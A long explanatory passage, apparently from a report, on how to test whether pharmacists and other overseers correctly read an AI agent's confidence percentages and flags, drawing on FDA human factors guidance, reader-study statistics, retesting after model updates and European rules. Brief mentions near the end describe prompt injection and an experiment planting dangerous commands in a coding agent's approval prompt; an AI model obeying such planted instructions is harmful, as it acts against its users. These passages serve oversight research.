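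Reader studies in medical imaging are a model for the second stage. In these studies, radiologists interpret a set of scans both with and without the AI, and researchers compare the results. According to the 2025 draft, such studies are typically the main evidence for AI devices that help doctors interpret images, because they show what the device does when its intended users work with it.

The hospital's version could compare the full review screen with a copy that lacks the percentages and flags. Each pharmacist would review one set of changes with the signals and another without, some weeks apart. Half the pharmacists would have the sets swapped, so that every change is reviewed both with and without the signals. Otherwise the signals might look helpful only because they came with an easier set. The comparison could show that the signals help pharmacists catch harmful changes that are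 flagged. It could also show that pharmacists miss more of the unflagged ones, if they read those less carefully when flags are present.

The study needs at least two measures, the share of harmful changes that pharmacists catch and the share of harmless ones they accept, because a pharmacist could catch every harmful change by escalating all changes. The plan should require the screen to pass on both. If passing either were enough, the screen would have two chances to pass by luck, and the team would have to set a stricter standard for each.

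The draft also recommends masking. Here, participants would not know which changes are harmful, and the experts who judge whether a change is harmful would not see the AI's output. The agent's developers should not see the test changes while they are still adjusting the agent. If the team rewords a label after looking at the results, it needs new data for the new label.

### Why 300 judgements are not 300 results

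Giving each participant many cases does little to make up for a small number of participants. Fifteen pharmacists who judge 20 changes each produce 300 judgements, but a pharmacist who thinks that unflagged changes have had a second check will probably miss one harmful change after another, and each miss after the first adds little new information.

Statisticians describe this with a within-person correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, a person's result on one case says nothing about their result on the next. At ρ = 1, everyone gets either all their cases right or all of them wrong. Let v be the variance of a single judgement and m the number of judgements per person. The variance of the sum of one person's judgements consists of m variances, each equal to v, and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average:

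(v ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the judgements were independent, it would be v ÷ m. The bracket on the right, called the design effect, is the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. A study's effective size is its number of judgements divided by the design effect. Assuming, for example, that ρ = 0.2, the 300 judgements have a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 and an effective size of 300 ÷ 4.8, or about 63. Adding more cases would hardly help, because at this correlation the effective size with 15 people can never exceed 15 ÷ 0.2 = 75.

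Ignoring the correlation can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose the pharmacists make 270 correct judgements out of 300, or 90%, and the plan requires the 95% interval to lie entirely above 85%. Treating the judgements as independent gives an interval of 87% to 93%, so the screen passes. Allowing for the correlation reduces the effective sample size to 63 and widens the interval to 83% to 97%, so the screen fails.

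The same arithmetic shows how many pharmacists the hospital needs to support its claim about catching 80% of harmful changes. Assume that the true rate is 90%, and that the team wants an 80% chance of getting a two-sided 95% interval that lies entirely above 80%. By the usual approximation, the number of independent decisions about harmful changes is

((1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8))² ≈ 108

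where 1.96 belongs to the 95% interval and 0.84 to the 80% chance of success. Multiplying by the design effect and dividing by the number of harmful changes that each person sees gives the number of pharmacists.

| Harmful changes per pharmacist | Design effect | Pharmacists needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 108 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 65 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 36 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 26 |

The bottom row requires the fewest pharmacists, but people search differently when harmful changes are common. At the natural rate of 2%, a pharmacist would have to review 1,000 changes to see 20 harmful ones. A realistic session of 100 changes contains two, so a study before sale would need about 65 pharmacists. Few hospitals employ that many, though a manufacturer could recruit them from several. Once the system is in use, planting harmful changes in the real queue over several months could reduce the number needed towards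 26.

Judgements of the same case are also correlated. If every pharmacist sees the same two harmful changes, the study could give a false impression of how well they would do with others, however many people take part. The team should write a few dozen harmful changes and give different ones to different participants. Imaging researchers call a design that samples both people and cases a multi-reader multi-case study. The same problem affects the five experts who judged the AI's mistaken classifications of blood cells, because they all saw the same six images. If the correlation between each expert's judgements were 0.2, their 30 judgements would be equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the shared images would reduce that number further.

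### Reporting intervals and user groups

A report of the diagnostic test should give counts and state the remaining uncertainty. "None of 15 pharmacists made this error, so the true rate could be as high as 18%" is better than "0% error rate", which makes it easy to forget how small the test was. The report should also give each group's results separately, since one group might think a missing flag means that somebody has checked the change.

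| Group | Misread the missing flag | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Doctors | 3 of 15 (20%) | 4% to 48% |
| Engineers | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| All participants | 3 of 45 (7%) | 1% to 18% |

Every error came from a doctor, which the bottom line of the table doesn't show. That line also assumes a workforce with equal numbers of each profession, which the hospital doesn't have. The intervals overlap too much to prove that doctors misread the flag more often, but three doctors with the same mistaken belief are reason enough to re-examine the screen.

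For the measured study, the 2025 draft recommends giving results for subgroups, including different skill levels where they matter. A manufacturer that makes a specific claim about one subgroup, such as newly trained pharmacists, needs enough participants from that subgroup to support the claim statistically. For other subgroups, the draft recommends a reasonable number of participants so that the results are meaningful.

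The intervals in this study have to account for repeated judgements by the same person. The draft mentions methods for clustered data and the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the existing one. For the hospital, it would draw pharmacists at random, allowing repeats, and keep each person's judgements together. It would calculate the catch rate in each of several thousand samples, and the middle 95% of those rates would form the interval. If the study is also meant to cover harmful changes that nobody has seen yet, the computer should redraw the changes too.

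An overall catch rate can also mislead if the session's mix of flagged and unflagged changes differs from the hospital's. In the realistic session, half of the harmful changes carry a flag, compared with 16 of 20 in the hospital. If pharmacists catch 95% of the flagged changes and 50% of the unflagged ones, the study's raw average is 72.5%, which is too low to support the hospital's claim. Weighted by how often each kind occurs in the hospital, the rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, which would support the claim if the interval were narrow enough. The team should also report the two rates separately, because a board that saw only the 86% would not know that pharmacists miss half of the harmful changes that the system fails to flag.

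## Tracing errors to their causes, fixing the display and retesting

Suppose 15 pharmacists review the sample set of 50 changes, and four of them accept a switch from milligrams to micrograms that the screen shows with 96% confidence and no flag. The error could kill somebody, so the team has to find out why they accepted it and whether a better screen would have prevented that. The team can't learn either from the 27% miss rate, because the four may have had different reasons for accepting the change.

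### Four reasons for one approval

In this test, a small grey label under each percentage reads "Chance of working as described. Not a measure of safety." The training course mentions that the system fails to flag one harmful change in five. For each of the four pharmacists, the team compares the screen recording, the answers to the knowledge questions and the debriefing interview.

| Participant | Recording | Knowledge answers | Interview | Likely cause |
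|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accepts after four seconds | Of 100 changes at 96%, "four are dangerous" | "What label?" | Did not see the label, so misunderstood what the 96% refers to |
| 6 | Accepts after five seconds | Remembers that one harmful change in five has no flag | "I didn't really believe that. Everything without a flag had been fine" | Disbelieved the number |
| 11 | Comes back from a phone call, accepts after two seconds and rushes the next six changes | All correct | "I was trying to catch up" | Too little time |
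| 14 | Rests the cursor on "micrograms" for 20 seconds, then accepts | All correct | "I took it for a typing error in your test material" | Artefact of the test |

The recordings of Participants 3 and 6 look alike, and Participants 11 and 14 gave the same answers to the knowledge questions, so the team needs recordings, knowledge questions and interviews. Interviews are the least dependable of the three. For example, if Participant 11 had spent 30 seconds on the change, the team should have doubted that participant's claim to have hurried.

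The team also has to ask why each cause arose. If it stopped at "Participant 3 misunderstood the percentage", it might reword the label, which wouldn't help someone who never saw it. Blaming a ringing phone for Participant 11's error wouldn't help either, because the hospital can't stop phones from ringing. In one of the FDA's hypothetical analyses, an interrupted user leaves some fields of a patient's record blank, and the FDA's root cause is that the device didn't point out the blank fields. For Participant 11, the root cause is similar: nothing on the screen made the change of unit obvious at a glance.

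Participant 6 had learned the right number but then relied on experience instead. In another of the FDA's examples, a user ignores a device's overheating warning because earlier warnings were false. The possible remedies are, in order, reducing false alarms, making the warning in the manual more prominent, and providing extra training.

Participant 14 resembles a user in the FDA's examples who did not check a component's expiry date because they did not expect a test to include expired parts. The agency accepts "test artefact" as a conclusion when the interview shows that the test conditions caused the error, but it warns that many such explanations may mean the whole test was too unrealistic. Participant 14's long pause over "micrograms" supports their account. The team should still ask what they would do about an apparent typing error at work, because dismissing it there would be a real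 use error.

Some of the 11 pharmacists who stopped the change may also have misread the 96%. Suppose two of them said that it measured safety, but happened to read the altered lines anyway. Then three of the 15 people misread the figure, although this led to only one approval, and the other two could accept the next harmful change because of the same mistake.

### When an error calls for a redesign

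The FDA illustrates its reasoning with an invented test of an infusion device, which delivers fluid into a patient's vein. Three participants started to purge the line (flush it with fluid) before disconnecting it from the patient. Observers couldn't tell why, but in interviews all three said that the purge options on the screen had confused them. Two participants who had made no error said the same. All five suggested improvements. The manufacturer redesigned the screen and tested it again, and nobody made the error, reported confusion or ran into a new problem.

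In a second example, American users type a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. A 70-kilogram patient weighs 154 pounds, so entering "154" would lead to 2.2 times the correct dose. The users did not know that the device expected kilograms, and the FDA suggests making the unit more noticeable. Participant 3 made much the same mistake. When the label on "96%" is hard to see, readers assume the meaning that seems most natural, as the American users did with the unit of weight.

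The FDA reaches a different conclusion about people who skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood glucose test. They had read the warning and understood the risk of infection, but said "that's just not how I do it". The agency judges that further changes to the interface probably wouldn't change the habit, and that the meter's benefits outweigh the risk of infection. It therefore treats that risk as acceptable residual risk, meaning the risk left after a manufacturer has taken every practicable measure.

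A manufacturer that wants to sell a device despite persistent serious use errors has to analyse the errors thoroughly and show that it cannot practicably make them less likely and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. Promising to fix a known design flaw in the next version is not enough.

A pharmacist might say "that's just not how I do it" about reading the altered lines of unflagged changes. The manufacturer of the review screen could not use that excuse as easily, because review software can keep the accept button inactive until the altered lines have been on the screen. A glucose meter, by contrast, can't detect whether somebody has wiped a finger.

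The manufacturer may also be able to improve the AI. The FDA defines true residual risk by what changes to the interface, labelling or user training could still achieve. This suits a device that works as intended but whose users make mistakes. In the hospital, the best remedy may be to retrain the flagging software to detect dangerous changes of unit. A manufacturer that had tried every screen layout but had not changed the flags would satisfy the FDA's wording without having done all it could.

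Suppose that after all these repairs pharmacists still miss one in ten of the unflagged harmful changes. At four such changes per 1,000, they would miss one harmful change in every 2,500 changes reviewed. The agent's benefit may well outweigh that risk if, in every 1,000 changes, it also fixes ten dangerous faults that would otherwise have stayed in the software, but probably not if it mostly corrects spelling.

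### Choosing a remedy

The FDA takes its ranking of remedies (safe design, then protective measures, then information) from the international standard for risk management, ISO 14971.

**Safe design** removes the chance of error or makes the right action easier. In one of the FDA's examples, a user swaps the fresh and used fluid of a dialysis machine because both containers have the same connector. Giving the two containers different connectors makes the wrong connection impossible. This is the only remedy in the FDA's sample analyses that needs no new test with users. Labels that make the containers look different would still need one, because people can overlook labels.

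The hospital could revoke the agent's permission to change dose units, and engineers could check this remedy without recruiting pharmacists. The hospital could also remove the accept button from every change below a set confidence, say 85%, so that the pharmacist can only reject or escalate it. (The FDA lists software interlocks among protective measures, so this block could also go in the second group.) In the sample set, the block would affect the ten changes at 80%, only one of which is harmful. The other three harmful changes, including the switch to micrograms, show 96% and would not be blocked. The block therefore helps only when the danger comes from failure.

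The FDA also counts clearer displays as safe design. The screen could state what the altered line will do: "A doctor who types 5 will now order 5 micrograms, not 5 milligrams." This would probably have helped Participants 3, 6 and 11, because it takes two seconds to read and doesn't depend on the reader's beliefs about percentages or flags. It would not correct Participant 3's belief that 96% means "safe", which could still lead that participant to approve the rounding rule for children's doses. The team should therefore also replace the grey label with a large heading, "Works as described: 96%".

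**Protective measures** are meant to prevent harm when the error still occurs. The hospital could require a second pharmacist to approve every change of unit. If each pharmacist misses 27% of such changes independently, both will miss about 7%. But two pharmacists who see the same screen may misread it in the same way, and if the second also sees the first one's approval, the combined miss rate could stay close to 27%.

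A second check takes time as well. Suppose that 40 unflagged changes in every 1,000 alter a unit and four of these are harmful, so that the rule adds 36 needless checks. Count each of these as one needless escalation, and approval of a harmful change as 19. If one pharmacist would miss a share m of the harmful changes and the second check catches everything, the rule is worthwhile when

4 × 19 × m > 36, so m > 47%

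The pharmacists in the test missed 27%, though they may miss more at work. If the hospital considers a harmful approval 99 times as bad as a needless check, the rule is worthwhile when pharmacists miss more than 9%, so the case for it is clear. The consequence line needs no second reviewer at either ratio, which is a good reason to try it first.

**Information for safety** includes notes, warnings and training. The hospital could add "One harmful change in five has no flag" to the screen. Such a note is easy to add but may not be enough. The hospital planners who opened an explanation of the uncertainty band still misread it, and Participant 6 knew the figure but didn't believe it. The FDA still wants labelling and training to cover any hazard that the design doesn't fully remove.

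### Why a promise of more training is not enough

After an unfavourable test result, the FDA does not accept a manufacturer's promise to "provide additional training" or reword the instructions without new data showing that the measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

The participants who made the errors had already taken the course, so the existing training failed for them. A longer course might work better, but it might also repeat what Participant 6 had heard and rejected. A manufacturer could still show that training works by testing a new course, such as one that lets pharmacists review past changes and discover for themselves that some unflagged ones were dangerous. New participants could take the course, wait a realistic time and then do the test.

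### Retesting the repaired screen

If a fix affects only part of the interface, the FDA allows the retest to focus on that part. The hospital's team should recruit new pharmacists, since the first 15 now know about the micrograms. It should also use a different harmful unit change, and include the rounding rule to find out whether the new heading corrected the belief that 96% means "safe". As in the original test, the number of participants limits what a clean result can prove.

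A retest also has to check for errors that the repair may introduce. A confirmation step might become a button that everybody presses without reading. Reviewers might also assume that a change without a consequence line has no consequences, which would recreate the problem of the missing flag. The set should therefore include a harmful change for which the software can't generate a consequence line.

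When a manufacturer fixes a device already on sale, the FDA recommends that the moderator also describe the known problem, show the old and new versions together, and ask whether the new one is better, will prevent the error or could cause other difficulties. These questions, like the knowledge questions, should follow the simulated review. Favorable answers don't show that users understand the new version, since a pharmacist may like the new heading and still misunderstand it.

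### An update that leaves the screen unchanged

A successful retest applies to the version of the system that the participants used. If developers later replace the AI model without changing the interface, the manufacturer has to decide whether the result still holds.

In the FDA's lesion-detector example, a short summary was enough because the interface hadn't changed. In the sample wording from FDA staff, the manufacturer states that the new algorithm doesn't affect the interface, labelling or training, that users, uses and settings remain the same, and that no further risk control measures are necessary. The manufacturer therefore submits no new user-test data.

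This is sensible for a lesion detector. The software marks spots on the image, and the doctor decides whether each one is a lesion. A better algorithm finds more lesions or marks fewer harmless spots, but a mark still means "look here", and the doctor can check it immediately. The meaning of an unmarked image changes somewhat, and a doctor who noticed the improvement might search less carefully. But searching less carefully is less likely to matter if the software misses fewer lesions.

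A confidence percentage is different because the overseer usually can't check it on the spot. Suppose the first version of the hospital's agent is well calibrated, and the developers release a second version that succeeds slightly more often.

| Shown on screen | Version 1: worked | Version 2: worked |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 495 of 500 (99%) | 693 of 700 (99%) |
| 96% | 288 of 300 (96%) | 192 of 200 (96%) |
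| 90% | 180 of 200 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| All changes | 963 of 1,000 (96.3%) | 965 of 1,000 (96.5%) |

This could happen if version 2 became more confident about the easier changes and marked them above 90%, leaving mostly difficult ones at 90%. A comparison of overall success rates would show a small improvement, even though changes marked 90% now fail twice as often as before.

For changes to dosage tables where one in three failures would hurt somebody, the chance of harm when the screen shows 90% confidence therefore rises from 3.3% to 6.7%, above the hospital's 5% threshold for escalation. The right decision is now to escalate, but a pharmacist who passed the test with version 1 has no way to notice because the screen looks the same.

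An update that corrects an inaccurate signal can also cause errors, because experienced users may have learned to compensate for it.

| Update | True success rate at "90%" | Newcomer who believes the figure | Experienced user who learned the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 makes the signal overconfident | Falls from 90% to 80% | 10 points too high | 10 points too high |
| A correction removes old overconfidence | Rises from 80% to 90% | Right | 10 points too low |

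After the correction, the experienced user would escalate sound changes to dosage tables, even though the developers had done exactly what they should.

Radiologists face the same difficulty. *Making AI Severity Scores More Reliable in Radiology* (2025), a summary of a journal article, warns that a score of 3 can mean different things before and after a software update, or in different companies' products. It describes a proposal to show two local error rates next to each score: the share of positive results that are wrong and the share of negative results that miss something. For the hospital's flags, these rates would be 75% and 0.4%. If the developers recalculated them after each update, reviewers could see that the flag's meaning had changed.

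The proposal includes a plan for an experiment in which radiologists would judge the same images with and without the error rates, but it reports no results. The hospital's estimate of the second rate would also be imprecise, because four missed changes among 935 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%. The hospital would have to discover all four misses before it could calculate even that estimate.

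### How the rules treat such an update

In the FDA's flowchart for submissions, a manufacturer first determines whether its product modifies an existing device, and then whether the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling have changed. If none has, the manufacturer needs only the brief summary and skips the next question, whether the modification affects a critical task. A manufacturer that looked only at the screen layout and saw no change would therefore not consider whether the task "interpret the percentage" had become more dangerous.

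A careful manufacturer could answer differently. The FDA's 2016 guidance counts all information that a device transmits as part of its interface, and one can argue that a 90% with a new meaning is new information. If the labelling states that 90 in 100 such changes work, the manufacturer also has to correct it, which counts as a change and leads to the question about critical tasks. But a manufacturer that had never explained what its percentage meant would have no such statement to correct and could more easily skip that question, so the least informative displays may receive the least scrutiny under the flowchart.

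If the update does affect a critical task, the next step in the flowchart is to decide whether the manufacturer should submit data from a new test, given the interface's history and complexity and whether existing risk controls are still adequate. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, Lenz (2026) describes this step as the main substantive addition since the 2022 draft. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, expects that it may spare some manufacturers from submitting test data but that inspectors may look more closely at the records they keep. In Lenz's experience, FDA reviewers expect to see the results of human factors studies, so manufacturers should be ready to share them even when the guidance doesn't call for them.

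The duty to manage risk is wider than these categories, which concern paperwork. For a modified device, the 2016 guidance calls for an analysis of every user interaction that the modification affects, "either directly or indirectly". An update that changes what 90% means affects the pharmacist's task indirectly, so the analysis should cover it.

### Planned changes to a model

Developers of AI devices often know that they will retrain a model. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, current edition August 2025) explains how they can get such changes authorised ahead of time. The plan describes each intended change, the data and tests the manufacturer will use, the results the new version must achieve, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer doesn't need another submission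 to release a version that follows it. The manufacturer must not release a version that fails the preset criteria if it can't resolve the failure.

In one hypothetical example, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and allows the share of unstable patients it detects to fall by no more than a small preset margin. The retrained version meets both conditions, so the manufacturer releases it, updates the labelling and informs users.

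A similar update in the hospital might cut false flags from 49 to 24 per 1,000 changes and correctly flagged harmful changes from 16 to 15. The share of flagged changes that are harmful would rise from 25% to 38%, and the share of harmful changes that go unflagged would rise from 20% to 25%. A pharmacist trained on version 1 would then underestimate both how likely a flagged change is to be harmful and how many harmful changes the flags miss, even though nearly everyone would call the update an improvement.

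The guidance includes questions for manufacturers about how they will announce updates, partly to ensure that new outputs are "correctly interpreted by users". Other questions cover whether tests on stored data are enough or users need to interact with the device, how to address usability, and how to show the software version to somebody reviewing an output. But these are only questions to consider, and both conditions in the intensive-care example concern the alarm's accuracy, not whether nurses understand what the alarm now means.

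The hospital's manufacturer could add its own condition, for example that the success rate at every displayed level stays within three percentage points of the figure on the screen. Version 2 would fail this condition at the 90% level. The developers could then recalibrate the display to show 80% for those changes, so that the pharmacists' existing understanding would remain correct. Keeping a number's meaning constant is usually easier than teaching every user a new one.

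The guidance mentions that a manufacturer might rerun old patient data through an updated model, which suggests a way to check this condition before release. If the update affects only how the system scores code changes, the developers can rescore last month's changes, whose results they already know. If the update also alters the code the agent writes, the old results no longer apply, and the developers need a new set of changes.

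The FDA will consider plans in which a model updates automatically, or differently in each hospital. For a pharmacist who works in two hospitals, a displayed 90% could then mean something different in each. If a model adapts continuously, no version lasts long enough to test with users, so the developers would have to use automatic recalibration to keep the meaning of the displayed figures constant.

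### When to test again

The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed.

| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| New model; every displayed figure keeps its meaning | Check calibration on records; no new user test |
| A displayed figure has a new meaning | Recalibrate the display; if that is impossible, explain the change and repeat the knowledge questions and relevant decisions |
| An overconfident display becomes accurate | Test experienced users, who may still subtract ten points |
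| The share of flagged or unflagged changes that are harmful shifts enough to alter a decision | Update the training and test how users interpret both |
| New wording, colour or position of a signal | Repeat the simulated review for the tasks it affects |
| New kind of user, or new powers for the agent, such as permission to edit allergy rules | Revise the risk analysis, then test the new critical tasks |
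| An incident, or a misreading that nobody had predicted | Trace the cause, repair the screen and retest the repair |

Several small updates can add up to a large change even if none of them falls into these rows on its own. In its guidance on planned changes, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The hospital's baseline should be the version that pharmacists last used in a successful test. If three updates each lower the success rate at 90% by two points, each would stay within a three-point limit when compared with the previous version, but their combined six-point drop from the baseline would exceed it.

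### Monitoring after release

The manufacturer should monitor both what the signal means and what users think it means. The FDA's monitoring questions are mostly about the device, including how the manufacturer will track harm by version, notice a decline in performance for some groups of patients, and record wrong diagnoses that are not serious enough to count as adverse events. The hospital can monitor calibration in a similar way. If the team investigates whenever 17 or more of 100 changes marked 90% fail, it would investigate needlessly about 2% of the time and detect a fall to an 80% success rate about four times in five.

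To monitor users, the team could ask a few pharmacists each month, "Of 100 changes shown at 90%, how many would you expect to work?" It should compare the answers with the current records and group them by how long each pharmacist has used the system. If the developers announce that 90% now means 80% and pharmacists still accept just as many of those changes to dosage tables, the announcement has probably not worked. The team could also plant harmful changes in the real queue to see whether people still catch them. For all of these checks, the hospital has to save the software version and the exact signals with each decision, since "accepted at 90%" is ambiguous after an update.

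The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. Returning to version 1 would be a quick remedy if version 2 proved overconfident, but it would change the meaning of the signal a second time. A pharmacist who had just learned to discount version 2's figures would discount version 1's too, and escalate sound changes. The manufacturer should therefore announce the return as clearly as the original update and check how pharmacists interpret the figures afterwards.

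## How AI interfaces are tested today

Whether an AI product goes through a test like the hospital's depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device. The FDA regulates only some health care AI applications as devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Even the hospital's agent might not qualify, since it edits software and doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. Developers of general chatbots and coding agents mostly decide for themselves what to test and publish.

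### What developers publish about their models

With each new model, large developers usually publish a system card, a long report on how the model behaved in tests before release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 section by section. The subjects include biological threats, cyberattacks, safeguards against harmful requests, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an agent reads. These tests all measure the model and its safeguards, and a developer could run them without showing users any confidence signals.

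Developers sometimes measure calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The expected calibration error was 0.7 percentage points before the training that prepared the model for users and 7.4 points afterwards. ChatGPT did not show people those confidence figures, so the result does not show how users interpret them. Google's model cards for Gemini mainly report benchmark scores, safety evaluations and known limitations.

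Published tests of whether users understand a product's signals are much harder to find. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands in Claude Code is a partial exception, because it tested people with the product's own approval prompt. If this were a medical device test, the manufacturer would have to go beyond the refusal rate and find out what the 910 testers who approved the dangerous command thought it would do.

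Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. But a reader can find an answer clear and still misjudge how likely it is to be right. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in answers even though the answers were no more accurate.

### Warnings, labels and prompts in use

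The most common warning on a chatbot is a fixed line near the text box, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning is true, but because it is the same for every answer, it doesn't help readers find the mistakes. A system that prints "90%" beside every output has the same problem.

Some labels vary with the content. In 2023, Google gave its chatbot a button that checks an answer against Google Search and colours the sentences. Green means the search found similar content, and orange means it found different content or nothing relevant. Sentences stay uncoloured if they make no factual claim or if the software had too little information to evaluate them.

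Each of the three states could mislead a reader. A green sentence may repeat a mistake that is common on the web. An orange one may be false or just obscure, and the reader can't tell which without checking. Readers may also assume that uncoloured sentences passed the check. A moderator could test for these misreadings in a few minutes by pointing to one sentence of each kind and asking what its colour, or lack of colour, means.

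Safeguards can also change how reliable an answer is. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, the system often passes it to a less capable model. A biologist who knows Fable's usual accuracy might then rely too much on the substitute's answer. The relevant question for testing the biologist's knowledge is which model wrote the answer.

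Coding agents communicate risk mostly through approval prompts. How often these prompts appear and how they are worded depend on the model and the company that builds the product. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for those companies, lists approvals, progress updates and final reports among the areas that need model-specific instructions. These messages make up much of what an agent's overseer reads.

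Anthropic has also made an automatic mode the default in Claude Code, so people approve fewer steps by hand. Users may take the absence of an approval prompt as a signal that a step is safe, when it means only that the automatic reviewer did not object.

### How academic experiments differ from device tests

Academic researchers have studied people's understanding more directly, but their larger experiments used tasks that need no professional knowledge. These experiments, with 200 to 373 participants each, involved coloured dots, incomes, puzzle pieces and suspected lies. The studies in which professionals used such displays had only five to 28 participants, and most fell short of the device minimum of 15 per user group.

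The AI in these experiments was also wrong far more often than an overseer would normally see. In four of them, its error rate was between 20% and 67%, compared with 5.7% in the hospital's calibration example. Frequent errors make an experiment efficient, but they also keep participants alert and give them reason to doubt the system. The results are probably better evidence of how well people can use a signal than of whether they will still use it after 500 uneventful changes.

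Most of the experiments report averages, such as accuracy, agreement with the AI or trust ratings. Trust ratings are the least useful of these for a designer, because a person can trust a system to the right degree for the wrong reason. A pharmacist who thinks 96% measures safety may give the same rating as one who knows what the figure means. Poelitz and colleagues avoided this problem by asking separate questions.

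The experiments have one clear advantage over the device method because they usually compare displays. If 15 pharmacists do well in a summative test, the result doesn't show whether they would have done as well without the percentage.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

The FDA's 2025 draft treats users' understanding as part of a device's validation. It describes usability as whether the intended users can use the device safely and effectively, including whether they "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply" information about it.

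The word "consistently" means that one good answer isn't enough to meet this standard. People who switch between meanings of "confidence", as some chatbot users did in Warren and colleagues' study, might pass or fail a single knowledge question by luck. The hospital's team could ask what 96% means for a one-line change, then ask again later about a long one.

The draft's usability appendix covers devices with no critical task, whose manufacturers may not have to submit a human factors validation report. These manufacturers can choose another way to test usability. If they use the results to show that a risk control works, they should submit a protocol and analysis plan fixed in advance and explain why the method is suitable. The test should show that users can both find the information and apply it. Pharmacists who can explain the percentage in a classroom but never open the panel that defines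 it would not meet this standard.

According to the appendix, users are prone to misinterpret the output of AI devices because they often can't check a recommendation independently. The problem is worse when users have little training in reading model outputs, no evident biological mechanism connects the input to the output, or the model changes through updates. The draft also warns that explanations and visualisations can themselves mislead users, and calls for manufacturers to validate them with appropriate tests.

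The draft also covers how well the human and the device perform together, especially when the device only advises a doctor. But good team performance does not prove that people read the signals correctly. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists would catch half of the harmful changes without signals. With signals, they catch all 16 flagged ones but approve the four unflagged ones, because they think no flag means safe. The team's catch rate rises from 50% to 80%, although every pharmacist misreads the missing flag. Someone comparing only the two rates would recommend the screen, and only a usability test would reveal its fault.

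An invented example in the draft shows that a signal can easily mislead even when its accuracy is well documented. The software analyses a heart recording to screen for "Disease X", and its positive message begins "Presence of Disease X", followed by advice to seek further evaluation. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the software correctly identifies 168 of them but also gives the positive message to 136 healthy patients. A doctor who took the opening words literally would therefore be wrong about 136 of the 304 positive results, or 45%.

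In the same example, the study required the lower ends of the software's confidence intervals to reach 75% for the share of sick patients identified and 50% for the share of positive results that were correct. The sample public summary has only one sentence on human factors, which states that the company did the testing and provided the documentation. A member of the public could learn how accurate the software is but not whether doctors understand "Presence of Disease X".

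The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor reported that it was among the FDA's top priorities for the coming year. The FDA had put it on its lower-priority B-list the year before.

### Seven risks and an international draft

EKFZ for Digital Health's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* summarises a guide that Mathias and other European researchers published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2026. They drew on usability standards, regulatory guidelines, research on AI in health care and discussions with experts, and concluded that existing requirements only partly cover the risks of human interaction with AI. They name seven such risks and make seven recommendations, which manufacturers can build into their existing documentation.

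The table below lists the seven risks with invented examples from the hospital. The last column shows where each risk would naturally fit in a manufacturer's usual files. One of those files is the use specification, which describes the intended users, purpose and setting.

| Risk | Example | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | The pharmacist takes 96% as a measure of safety | Risk analysis and knowledge tasks |
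| Miscalibrated trust | An experienced user still discounts figures that are now accurate | Description of user groups |
| Automation bias | The pharmacist accepts an unflagged change of unit without reading it | Simulated review in the final test |
| Deskilling | After a year, the pharmacist no longer spots a wrong unit without a flag | Monitoring plan |
| Technostress | Constant prompts wear the pharmacist out | Use specification and interviews |
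| Indication creep | The hospital starts using the agent on its blood-bank software | Use specification and monitoring plan |
| System changes or different modes | The pharmacist doesn't know that an administrator has raised the flag threshold | Risk analysis and interface design |

A final test can reveal the misreadings in the top three rows within an afternoon. It can hardly reveal deskilling, which takes months, or indication creep, which begins when someone ignores the use specification used to design the test. For these problems, the guide recommends continued monitoring after sale, including of usage patterns, misuse and over-reliance. The guide is still a proposal, and EKFZ for Digital Health says the next step is pilot projects with actual devices.

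National regulators coordinate their approaches through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April, shows what regulators in several countries are worried about, though it is neither regulation nor guidance. The information risks it lists include a missing explanation of the probability of error. The risks for interaction with people include over-reliance, under-reliance, alert fatigue and "verification fatigue". Verification fatigue presumably comes from too much checking, so a pharmacist could experience it even when the system flags nothing.

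The draft also separates explainability, which concerns how a system works, from interpretability, which concerns what its output means in the context of its purpose. To use confidence signals, overseers mainly need interpretability. The pharmacist has to know what the agent's 96% refers to, but not how the agent arrived at it.

IMDRF recommends human factors work with representative users to find hazards and validate the measures against them, and it lists IEC 62366-1 among its references. It adds that over-reliance and similar risks may develop over time and go undetected in both testing and early use. If so, manufacturers need to keep checking for these risks after a successful summative test.

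### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to making correct interpretation a legal requirement. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Providers have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be enabled to

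- understand the system's capacities and limitations
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- "correctly interpret" its output
- disregard, override or reverse that output
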